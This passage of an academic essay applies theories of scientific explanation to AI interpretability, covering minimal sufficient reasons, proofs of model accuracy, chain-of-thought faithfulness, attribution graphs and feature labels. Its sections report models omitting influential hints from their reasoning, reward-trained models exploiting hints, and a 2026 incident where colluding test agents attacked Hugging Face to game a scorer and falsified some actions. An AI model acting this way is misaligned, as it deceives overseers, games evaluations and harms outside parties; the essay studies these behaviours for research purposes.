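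Valentino and Freitas (2022) note in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* that Hempel's conditions do not exclude irrelevant premises. Requiring minimality removes some of them. Suppose the network has a fourth input, x₄, with a weight of 0. The forward pass still multiplies x₄ by 0 and adds the result, so a full derivation includes x₄, but no minimal sufficient reason does. Minimality would also remove the birth control pills from the explanation of why John Jones isn't pregnant, but only because the pills occasionally fail in women. If they never failed, taking them would be a minimal sufficient reason.

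The procedure also either keeps a value or discards it, and never makes it less exact. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a program that takes two whole numbers and outputs 1 if at least one of them is positive. For the numbers 3 and 2, the minimal explanations are "the first number is 3" and "the second number is 2", though any positive number in either place would have given the same output. Strevens would weaken "is 3" to "is positive", which better describes what mattered.

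### An input that the program never read

Now suppose that someone writes an ordinary program for "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". It works like this:

1. Read x₁. If it is 0, output 0 and stop.
2. Read x₂. If it is 1, output 1 and stop.
3. Read x₃ and output its value.

Given (1, 1, 1), the program stops at the second step without reading x₃. Yet {x₁, x₃} is a minimal sufficient reason, because those two values would have guaranteed the output whatever x₂ had been. It is a sound deductive explanation with no superfluous premise, but it is false that the program output 1 because x₁ and x₃ were 1. The value of x₃ played no part in producing the output, just as the arsenic that Jones ate before the bus hit him played no part in his death.

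This conflicts with a natural description of the method. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) says that the minimality condition identifies "the inputs the model actually relies on". That is true of the program in general, since it reads x₃ for some inputs, but not of this run.

A neural network, unlike this program, uses all its inputs in every forward pass, but one part of a network can cancel another. For example, a network with an added unit that computes h = max(0, x₃ − x₂), and that outputs 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ + h > 2.5, gives the same output as the earlier network for all eight possible inputs. For (1, 1, 1), however, x₂ cancels x₃, so h is 0 and x₃ contributes nothing to the total of 3. In the earlier network, x₂ and x₃ each added 1 to a total of 4. The two networks and the program have the same sufficient reasons, but for this input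 the earlier network adds x₃ to its sum, the new network cancels it, and the program does not read it.

A definition that considers only which inputs lead to which outputs cannot separate these cases, however it is refined. Darwiche and Hirth adopt this restriction deliberately. They translate a classifier into a diagram that gives the same output as the classifier for every input, and then analyse the diagram. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. The set {x₁, x₃} belongs to a description that is only behaviourally faithful.

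Darwiche and Hirth avoid the false because-sentence by saying that a decision is made "because" of certain values only if these form its only sufficient reason. Their example is an admissions program that accepts anyone who passed the entrance exam and also has a previous application, high grades or work experience. Susan passed and has high grades, but she has no previous application or work experience, so the program accepts her because she passed and has high grades. Greg passed and has a previous application and work experience, but his grades are low. His acceptance has two sufficient reasons, so Darwiche and Hirth do not make a because-statement about it.

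The rule is safe because, if a decision has only one sufficient reason, changing any value in that reason would change the decision, so the program must have used that value. But the rule gives no explanation in some cases where a true one exists. If the admissions program checked Greg's earlier application and then stopped, it accepted him because he had passed the exam and applied before. This is a singular explanation of the kind Ruben defends, and it can't be determined from the sufficient reasons alone.

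### Proofs about a model's accuracy

Deduction should do better with regularities, which the argument theory fits most naturally. One such regularity is that a particular model is nearly always right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small models, each from a different random start, to output the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of all such sequences. The researchers then devised 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

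To shorten the proofs, the researchers first worked out from the weights how the models do the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The models are one-layer transformers, simple relatives of the networks behind most language models. A transformer's attention mechanism gives each item in a sequence a share of influence on the output. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the model outputs a copy of whichever number gets the most attention, so it usually outputs the largest.

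The strategies differ greatly in how much calculation they need and how much accuracy they guarantee:

| Proof strategy | Calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers together and assume the worst about them | about 2 million | 70.2% |
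| The same, without using the fact that some parts of the model barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the model on every sequence requires no understanding of it. The strategy that guarantees 95.3 per cent relies on the structure of this type of network, which ensures that a model is right about a mixed sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones. The shortest proofs use the whole account of how the model works. Where the researchers had no account of a part of the model, the proof has to assume that part behaves in the worst possible way, which lowers the guarantee.

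Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer of the model's numbers unexplained, and that accurate understanding raised the guaranteed accuracy even among proofs of the same length. Some of the short proofs replace the model's real attention pattern with a simplified one in which only the size of a number matters. The closer a model's attention was to the simplified pattern, the more accuracy these proofs guaranteed.

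This supports Friedman and Kitcher's view that an explanation should derive a lot from a little. It also shows a drawback that is usually hard to see in their examples from physics. The longest proof derives the fact that needs explaining, an accuracy of 99.92 per cent, but gives no insight into why it holds. A short proof reveals much more about why the models succeed, but it establishes only that they succeed at least 70 per cent of the time. Hempel required the explanandum itself to follow from the premises, so by his standard the short proof explains a weaker fact.

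The method is also hard to extend to larger models. Approximations leave small errors, and in a network with several stages a proof must allow for the worst way the errors could combine. When the researchers approximated several of the model's components separately, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation people could understand of why such errors do not build up. They suggest replacing strict proofs with heuristic guarantees based on how errors typically combine. Such an argument would be closer to Hempel's inductive model than to his deductive one.

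These results are from 2024 and concern toy models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) draws from them a general method for grading explanations found by other means. Researchers turn the explanation into a proof, then measure the explanation's accuracy by how tight the proof's guarantee is and its simplicity by how short the proof is. Guarantees for single outputs have become narrower. *FAME* guarantees a network's label only for inputs within a chosen distance of the original, so each pixel outside the explanation can change only slightly.

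### Arguments that a model writes

Many language models write out a line of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. This is an argument in the everyday sense, with the answer as its conclusion. It may be a good reason to believe the answer, but it may not explain why the model gave that answer. Hempel drew a similar distinction between reasons for believing a forecast and an explanation of the weather. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

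*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known test, from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint about the answer, using six types of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When models had learned through trial-and-error training to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought mentioned the hints.

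Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. He put 498 questions to each model without a hint and then with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched from another answer to the one in the hint, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

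| What the hint claimed | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

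(The remaining type of hint only changed the order of the options.)

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in this experiment, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging them and possible updates to the model. A second method of judging the same texts, which relied partly on keywords, gave a rate of 94.8 per cent. The results establish that chains of thought often omit something that changed the answer, but the percentages vary too much with the experiment and the judging method to measure a fixed property of a model.

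A text that leaves out the hint but gives some of what led to the answer need not be false, and could be what Ruben calls a partial explanation. It is false if the steps it presents as leading to the answer played no part. Young's hints were always wrong, so a text that argues for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint must contain a mistake, which a careful reader might find. Helpful hints are harder to detect because the written argument can be sound throughout. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

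The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is A longer than B?" and "Is B longer than A?", and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of those arguments probably did not produce the answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

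Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra calculation that writing the text allows, even though the words don't reflect it. Or its choice of words may encode information that readers can't see. Each needs its own test, such as planting hints, altering the text to see whether the answer gets worse, or rewording it without changing its meaning. They say no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

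They also report that OpenAI found chains of thought from GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models and in some situations less faithful. The model can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less of it in the more powerful ones. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that all existing measures of faithfulness are proxies, because nobody has an independent record of a model's underlying reasoning to check the text against.

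### What a guarantee is good for

Sufficient reasons, by contrast, come with a proof. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that the proof guarantees the label but not the model's confidence in it. A network might give "wolf" a probability of 99 per cent for one photograph and 51 per cent for another, even though both share the fixed values.

Within those limits, people can use a deduction to learn how a model treats inputs that nobody has tried. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second admissions program, which accepts applicants who have passed the exam if they meet any of the earlier grounds or come from a rich town. Susan comes from a rich town, so there are now two sufficient reasons for accepting her: the exam with her grades, and the exam with her home town. Her case has the form "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". An auditor can infer that the program would have accepted her with low grades,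 and that it treats some applicants differently only because of where they live. The auditor might never have learned this from past decisions if everyone from a rich town also had high grades.

Susan may also want to know whether her home town helped her get in this time. If the program looked at her grades and stopped, her home town didn't help. To find out, someone has to examine what the program did with her application, because both sufficient reasons would be the same if it had looked at her home town first.

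## Singular causal explanations of model outputs

A programmer can find out whether Susan's home town helped her get in by reading the admissions program's code and logging each step. Researchers can log every activation in a neural network too, but the log doesn't show which activations mattered, so they intervene. To support a sentence of the form "the model answered A because part P was in state S", they take these steps:

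1. Run the model on the input and record its activations and its answer, A.
2. Run it again on the same input, but set P to another value, such as zero or the value it has for a different input.
3. Hold certain other parts at the values recorded in the first run, and let the rest of the forward pass run normally.
4. Compare the two answers.

If the answer changes, P's state made a difference to it. The two runs differ only in what the researchers changed and its effects, and few sciences allow such a clean comparison. The result still depends on which value the researchers give P and which other parts of the model they hold fixed.

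### Attribution graphs

Researchers first need to know which parts of a model are worth testing. Single units are poor candidates because most respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for this problem. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

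A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word of a text to another, and layers that process the information at each word. The researchers trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce what the processing layers do. It uses many features (30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku), only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled features mainly by reading texts that activate them.

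The transcoder is an imperfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller research model's processing layers with their largest transcoder for that model, the most likely next word stayed the same for only half of their test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add *error nodes*, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original layers, and fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the model's output for that prompt.

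The corrections also make the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. If an earlier feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ, and *w* is the strength of its connection to a later feature *t* on this prompt, then *s* contributes *a*ₛ × *w* to *t*. The total input to *t* is the sum of these contributions. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the contributions, with arrows leading from the words of the prompt through the features to the model's answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that matter least. With the usual settings, it removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and the graph accounts for about 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour.

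### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features that promote naming a capital together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

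The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

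They then found the corresponding California features using a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the sentence "the model answered 'Austin' because its Texas features were active". It also supports the contrastive claim that the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because Texas features rather than California features were active.

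The swap is better evidence than suppression alone. The researchers suppress a feature by pushing its activation below zero, which never happens in normal use, so a change in the answer might show only that they had disrupted the model. The swap made the model name the capital of California, which disruption alone would be unlikely to do. It also worked despite the shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", though the shortcut may still have contributed to the original answer. Some other swaps needed stronger activation, mainly when the new features were for a place that wasn't a US state.

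Part of the agreement between graph and model follows from the method. In these interventions, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and block a change's indirect effects until after a chosen layer, so up to that layer the effects on other features must match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They chose their groups of features before measuring the effects, but according to Ameisen and colleagues, the researchers typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect.

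### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes affect other parts of the graph, but nothing in the graph explains why they have the values they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal.

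Fixed attention patterns cause a different gap. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that was active at option B because B was correct. This explanation is true, but it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is what most people would want to know. That step depended on where the model's attention went, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed.

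The graphs also normally include only active features, but a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone whose name it recognises, part of the reason may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive. This explanation cites an absence as a cause, as does "the plant died because nobody watered it". To find which inactive features matter, researchers have to compare prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

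Simplifying a graph makes it less complete. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure how much of the important input to a graph's features comes from other features rather than from error nodes or parts they removed. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. The smallest graph is the easiest to turn into a because-sentence, but it leaves out more of what produced the answer.

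In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making such graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

### A part with a backup

An intervention that changes nothing can also mislead. Suppose a small network receives a number *a* and has two internal units, M and B:

- M = *a*
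- B = max(0, *a* − M)
- output = M + B

If *a* is 1, then M is 1, B is 0 and the output is 1. Suppose someone sets M to 0 to test whether M produced this output. B then becomes max(0, 1 − 0) = 1, and the output is still 1. No value of M would bring the output below 1, since M + max(0, 1 − M) equals the larger of M and 1. Anyone who relied on this test would conclude that M had nothing to do with the output, even though M supplied all of it.

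M is like the bus that killed Jones, and B is like the arsenic that would have killed him anyway. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that handles such cases. It concerns *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular outcome, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The definition applies to a set of variables and equations that describe how they affect one another. Certain variables' having their actual values caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

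- The variables did have those values, and the outcome did occur.
- If these variables had had some other values, the outcome would not have occurred, provided that we hold a suitable set of other variables (possibly none) at their *actual* values.
- No smaller group of the variables meets both of these conditions.

In the network, B's actual value was 0. If we hold B at 0 and set M to 0, the output falls to 0 + 0 = 0. So M being 1 caused the output to be positive.

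B's being 0 did not cause the output to be positive, because B is never negative and the output would have been positive whatever value B had. But it was one of the causes of the output being exactly 1, since the output would have been 2 if B had been 1.

In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Billy's rock didn't in fact hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference whatever else we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle.

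Earlier versions of the definition allowed situations in which Billy had not thrown, and needed a further condition to prevent wrong results. Halpern restricted the test to actual values because people who argue that Suzy broke the bottle point to what really happened. He says he knows of no convincing way to prove the definition correct.

The definition also distinguishes the two networks that have the same sufficient reasons. Both output 1 when all three inputs are 1. In the first, which adds 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, changing either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves the total at 3, above the threshold of 2.5. Changing both lowers the total to 2, so x₂ and x₃ are a cause only together. In the second network, x₂ cancels x₃, and the added unit h is 0. If we hold h at 0 and change x₂, the total falls to 2 and the output to 0 regardless of the value of x₃, so x₂ is a cause by itself.

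A critic could object that the test puts a network into a state it would never reach on its own. When M is 0 and *a* is 1, the network's own rule sets B to 1, but the test holds it at 0. This objection is good if the question is how the network would behave without M, but weaker if the question is what produced this output, since B contributed nothing to it.

### Backup heads

Real networks have backups too. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which move information separately. They found heads that copied the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they disabled these, other heads that had previously done little, which they called backup heads, copied the name instead. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported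 that disabling a whole attention layer of a language model could lead another layer to compensate, which they named the Hydra effect.

If the answer stays the same when a researcher disables an attention head, that doesn't show that the head did nothing, because backups may have taken over. To find out, the researcher should hold the possible backups at their values from the original run. This requires either a good guess about where the backups are or a method that holds everything fixed except one route through the network.

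The choice of variables is one of two choices that affect the result even if nobody makes a mistake. If a description of the broken bottle mentions only the two throws, and not which rock hit, Halpern's definition counts the throws as a joint cause and does not distinguish Suzy's part from Billy's. Researchers could run into the same problem if they treat a whole layer as one variable when one head in it is the backup for another.

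The other is what counts as a normal value. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that the equations alone don't settle what caused what, and added a theory of defaults, meaning what normally happens. A plant that died would have lived if the gardener had watered it, or if a passing stranger had, but people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. An activation has no comparable duty to set its normal value, so researchers may compare it with zero, with its average or with its value on another prompt, and these comparisons can give different answers. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that standard scores for explanations of this type are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers disable a part of the model.

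### When the sentence is a full explanation

Halpern's definition helps decide whether a because-sentence is true, and Ruben's test helps decide whether a true one is a full explanation. "The output was positive because M was 1" passes Ruben's test, because B is never negative, so the output is positive whenever M is 1. "The output was 1 because M was 1" is only partial, because it doesn't mention that B was 0.

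"The model answered 'Austin' because its Texas features were active" is an incomplete explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave other answers, so a full explanation has to mention those features too. It would also have to include whatever the error nodes and attention patterns contributed.

Cartwright doubted that nature provides enough exceptionless laws for a test like Ruben's. Networks avoid this difficulty because their weights determine exactly which conditions are enough for an output. In an ordinary transformer, the activations that any one layer passes to the next, across every word of the text, determine all the later calculations. A list of those activations would be a full explanation by Ruben's standard, but it would be no easier to understand than the forward pass itself. In practice, researchers give partial explanations,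 and a completeness score roughly measures how partial they are.

### One prompt or many

Researchers who study the Dallas prompt, like Ruben's student with the test tube, usually want to explain a regularity rather than one particular case. They want to know whether the model answers questions of this kind in two steps, and one prompt can show only that it sometimes does. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and say that they can't guarantee the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

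The addition example comes closest to explaining a regularity. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" by several routes at once. On one route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which has the wrong last digit but is about the right size.

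This result does not establish that the model added 9 to 9, although that sum does end in 8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 9 instead, the model answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2. They warn against reading too much into such results.

Since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the researchers could check how each feature behaves on all of them. They also found that some connections between features don't depend on the prompt. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This explains why the model gets the last digit right for a class of sums.

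Such general connections are much harder to interpret outside arithmetic. Many connected features are never active together, so their connections have no effect in practice. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. The sentence "the model said 'during' because this feature was active" could therefore be true of one prompt and false of another. Their long-term aim is an explanation whose parts and connections hold for every prompt, and they say that their method falls short of it.

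### Explaining an incident

Sometimes the particular event is what matters, as with Vesuvius. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to explain why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

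The investigators asked why the agents attacked Hugging Face when their tasks did not require it and they recognised that it was outside their instructions. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought. They also talked at some length to nine researchers.

METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automatic scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. Others joined because they expected the results to be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

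The agents also believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' belief can explain the attack even if there was no check, so the explanation depends on what they believed about the scoring system as well as on what the system was.

METR's answer contains no law, and it would be hard to supply one. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 1,200 of them joined in the unauthorised communication, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. A defender of Hempel might cite this as a statistical regularity, but it shows only that joining was usual in that group. METR explains what the agents did by what they were trying to achieve, and this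 explanation would be the same if the percentage were unknown. By Ruben's standard the explanation is partial, because some agents in similar circumstances did not join.

This evidence differs in type from the evidence about Dallas. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators could not rerun the events with solvable tasks, or without the belief in a check, to see whether the attack would still happen. They had to rely on what the agents wrote and the timing of their actions. Chains of thought often leave out things that influenced an answer, which is one reason to keep the word "seemed". However, the stated motive fits the agents' situation. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so finding a legitimate solution would not have been a realistic aim.

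METR lists other weaknesses. Some communication was missing from the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests. The text was far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

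The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted one another's requests, but METR did not look into this possibility. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. On Lewis's view, the answer would add an earlier part of the same causal history without replacing the explanation in terms of what the agents were trying to do in July.

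### Mechanisms

Philosophers who write about interpretability usually class its explanations as causal and, more specifically, mechanistic. Researchers explain a system's behaviour mechanistically by identifying its parts, what each part does and how they work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are "model-level", "ontic", "causal-mechanistic" and "falsifiable". "Ontic" fits their view that a network's internal calculations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract. An attribution graph is falsifiable because an intervention can have a different effect from the one predicted from the graph.

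Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares research in explainable AI (XAI) with biology and neuroscience. He describes three activities. In *decomposition*, researchers divide a system into parts or a task into simpler tasks. In *localisation*, they find out which part performs which task. In *recomposition*, they put their findings together into a working model. One of his examples is a study in which Cammarata and colleagues (2021) worked out how a group of units in an image-recognition network detects curves, then built the same procedure into a new network from scratch. Successfully rebuilding a mechanism is further evidence that researchers have understood it, though the rebuilt version could do the same job in a different way.

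Appealing to mechanisms doesn't settle the dispute between Hempel and Ruben. Rabiza quotes Stuart Glennan's definition of a mechanism, in which the parts interact "according to direct causal laws". Hempel could use those laws as premises. Ruben could reply that "the model said 'Austin' because its Dallas features activated its Texas features" describes the mechanism at work on one occasion without stating any law. The mechanistic approach gives both of them intermediate steps that a derivation of outputs from inputs can leave out.

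### Whether singular explanations help with prediction

A critic may object that explanations of single outputs are of little use without something general. Hempel thought an explanation should give grounds for expecting what happened, and people who study AI models usually want to know what a model will do next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that what needs explaining about a network is how it *generalises*, using patterns from its training data to handle new inputs. By that standard, an explanation of one answer is at best a step towards what researchers want.

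The network with a backup strengthens the objection. The output was positive because M was 1, but an engineer who knew only this might remove M and expect the output to fall to zero. In fact, B would keep it at 1. To predict the effect of removing M, the engineer needs the equation for B, which is a generalisation about the network.

Ruben's defender can answer that this shows what prediction needs, not what explanation needs. The engineer is right about why the output was positive. The mistake is to assume that a cause in one case is indispensable in the next. A cause need not be indispensable even in its own case, since Jones would have died that day without the bus that killed him.

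Singular explanations can also suggest what to expect in other cases, because the features in them may occur again. Lindsey and colleagues found the California features on the Oakland prompt and used them to change the answer to the Dallas prompt. They could not have known in advance that this would work, but the graphs for the two prompts gave them a reason to try. Ruben's account allows for this sort of generality.

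Further tests would then have to establish how far the expectation extends. The twelve "during" prompts show that it may not extend even to other prompts with the same answer. Similarly, METR's findings give companies a reason to remove impossible tasks from their tests. Whether removing them would prevent another attack depends partly on what the agents had learned in training, and nobody can infer that from the agents' motives in July alone.

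## Descriptions of internal features and what they explain

"The model answered 'Austin' because its Texas features were active" is a good explanation only if "Texas" is the right word for those features. To keep the case simple, suppose that a single *direction* does the work. A direction is a fixed way of weighting a layer's activations and adding them up, so every pattern of activation has one value along it. On the Dallas prompt, we can then describe the same internal state in two ways:

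- The value along this direction is 7.
- The model represents Texas.

### A number and a meaning

Ruben treats temperature and mean kinetic energy as one property under two conceptualisations, but having the value 7 along this direction and representing Texas are different properties. In a network with other weights, a value of 7 along the same direction might represent French verbs, or nothing. And if someone halved the value and doubled every weight that acts on it, 3.5 would do what 7 does now. The label "Texas" therefore adds a claim that could be false.

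Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, spell out this added claim with three conditions from earlier work by Harding. In the context of a task, an internal state represents something if:

- The state carries information about that thing.
- The system uses this information to perform the task.
- The state can misrepresent the thing.

The Texas features seem to meet all of these. They were active on a prompt about Dallas, and replacing them with the California features changed the answer to what it would be if Dallas were in California.

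Some philosophers doubt that activations mean anything. Schuster and Boge quote Boge's earlier description of weights and activations as "merely adjustable parameters devoid of content", but they describe this as a lack of content from the outset (*ab initio*). A state could still acquire content from what it does in a trained network, which is what the three conditions require.

Both descriptions help explain the answer. The number, together with the weights and the rest of the layer's activations, is enough to deduce "Austin". But it is too exact, because 6.9 would presumably have led to the same answer, and it doesn't show what "Austin" has to do with the question. As long as it is true, the label shows why the model named the capital of the right state and gives us a reason to expect "Austin" if the prompt mentions Houston instead.

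The wording of a label matters even when two labels refer to the same thing. Texas is the state whose capital is Austin, but a model could represent Texas without any information about its capital, so "represents" is not a transparent context. If we said that the model answered "Austin" because it represented the state whose capital is Austin, we would be assuming the step from state to capital, which is part of what needs explaining.

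### Labels that fit every example

Suppose researchers collect the fifty texts that activate the direction most, and all fifty are about Texas. If each text also names a city there, "a city in Texas" fits the examples as well as "Texas" does. The heart and the kidney raise the same problem, because if every animal in a collection has both organs, researchers can't tell from the collection which one a detector responds to.

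Anyone can write a text that fits one label for a direction but not another, whereas biologists can't easily produce an animal with a heart and no kidneys. For example, "Texas joined the United States in 1845" is about the state and names no city, so if the direction is active on this sentence, "a city in Texas" is the wrong label. However, researchers will write such a sentence only if they have thought of the rival label, and no finite set of texts excludes every rival.

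Researchers test a feature's label in two main ways. In a prediction test, a person or another language model sees only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on new texts. The label's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations. In an intervention test, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature and check whether the output changes as the label suggests. The prediction test gives evidence about whether the feature carries the information the label describes, while the intervention test gives evidence about whether the model uses that information. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, since a network may carry information that no later layer uses.

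### A description that works but misleads

Language models can also write labels. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this on meanings they had created, so they knew what each description should say. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent the word, using example answers with one trait, such as flattery. The model learned to give flattering answers when a prompt used the word to ask for them.

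They then asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description, and measured the effect. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's usual behaviour and 100 per cent is behaviour that matches the example answers.

| Trait | Invented word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
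| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven traits | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions do well on this test, but it measures how a description affects the model, not what a person learns from it. When the researchers prompted Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it produced "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call words like this "machine-only synonyms". As a feature's label, "lack" would pass an intervention test but mislead a reader, who would expect answers about shortages rather than short answers.

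### Matching a network to an algorithm

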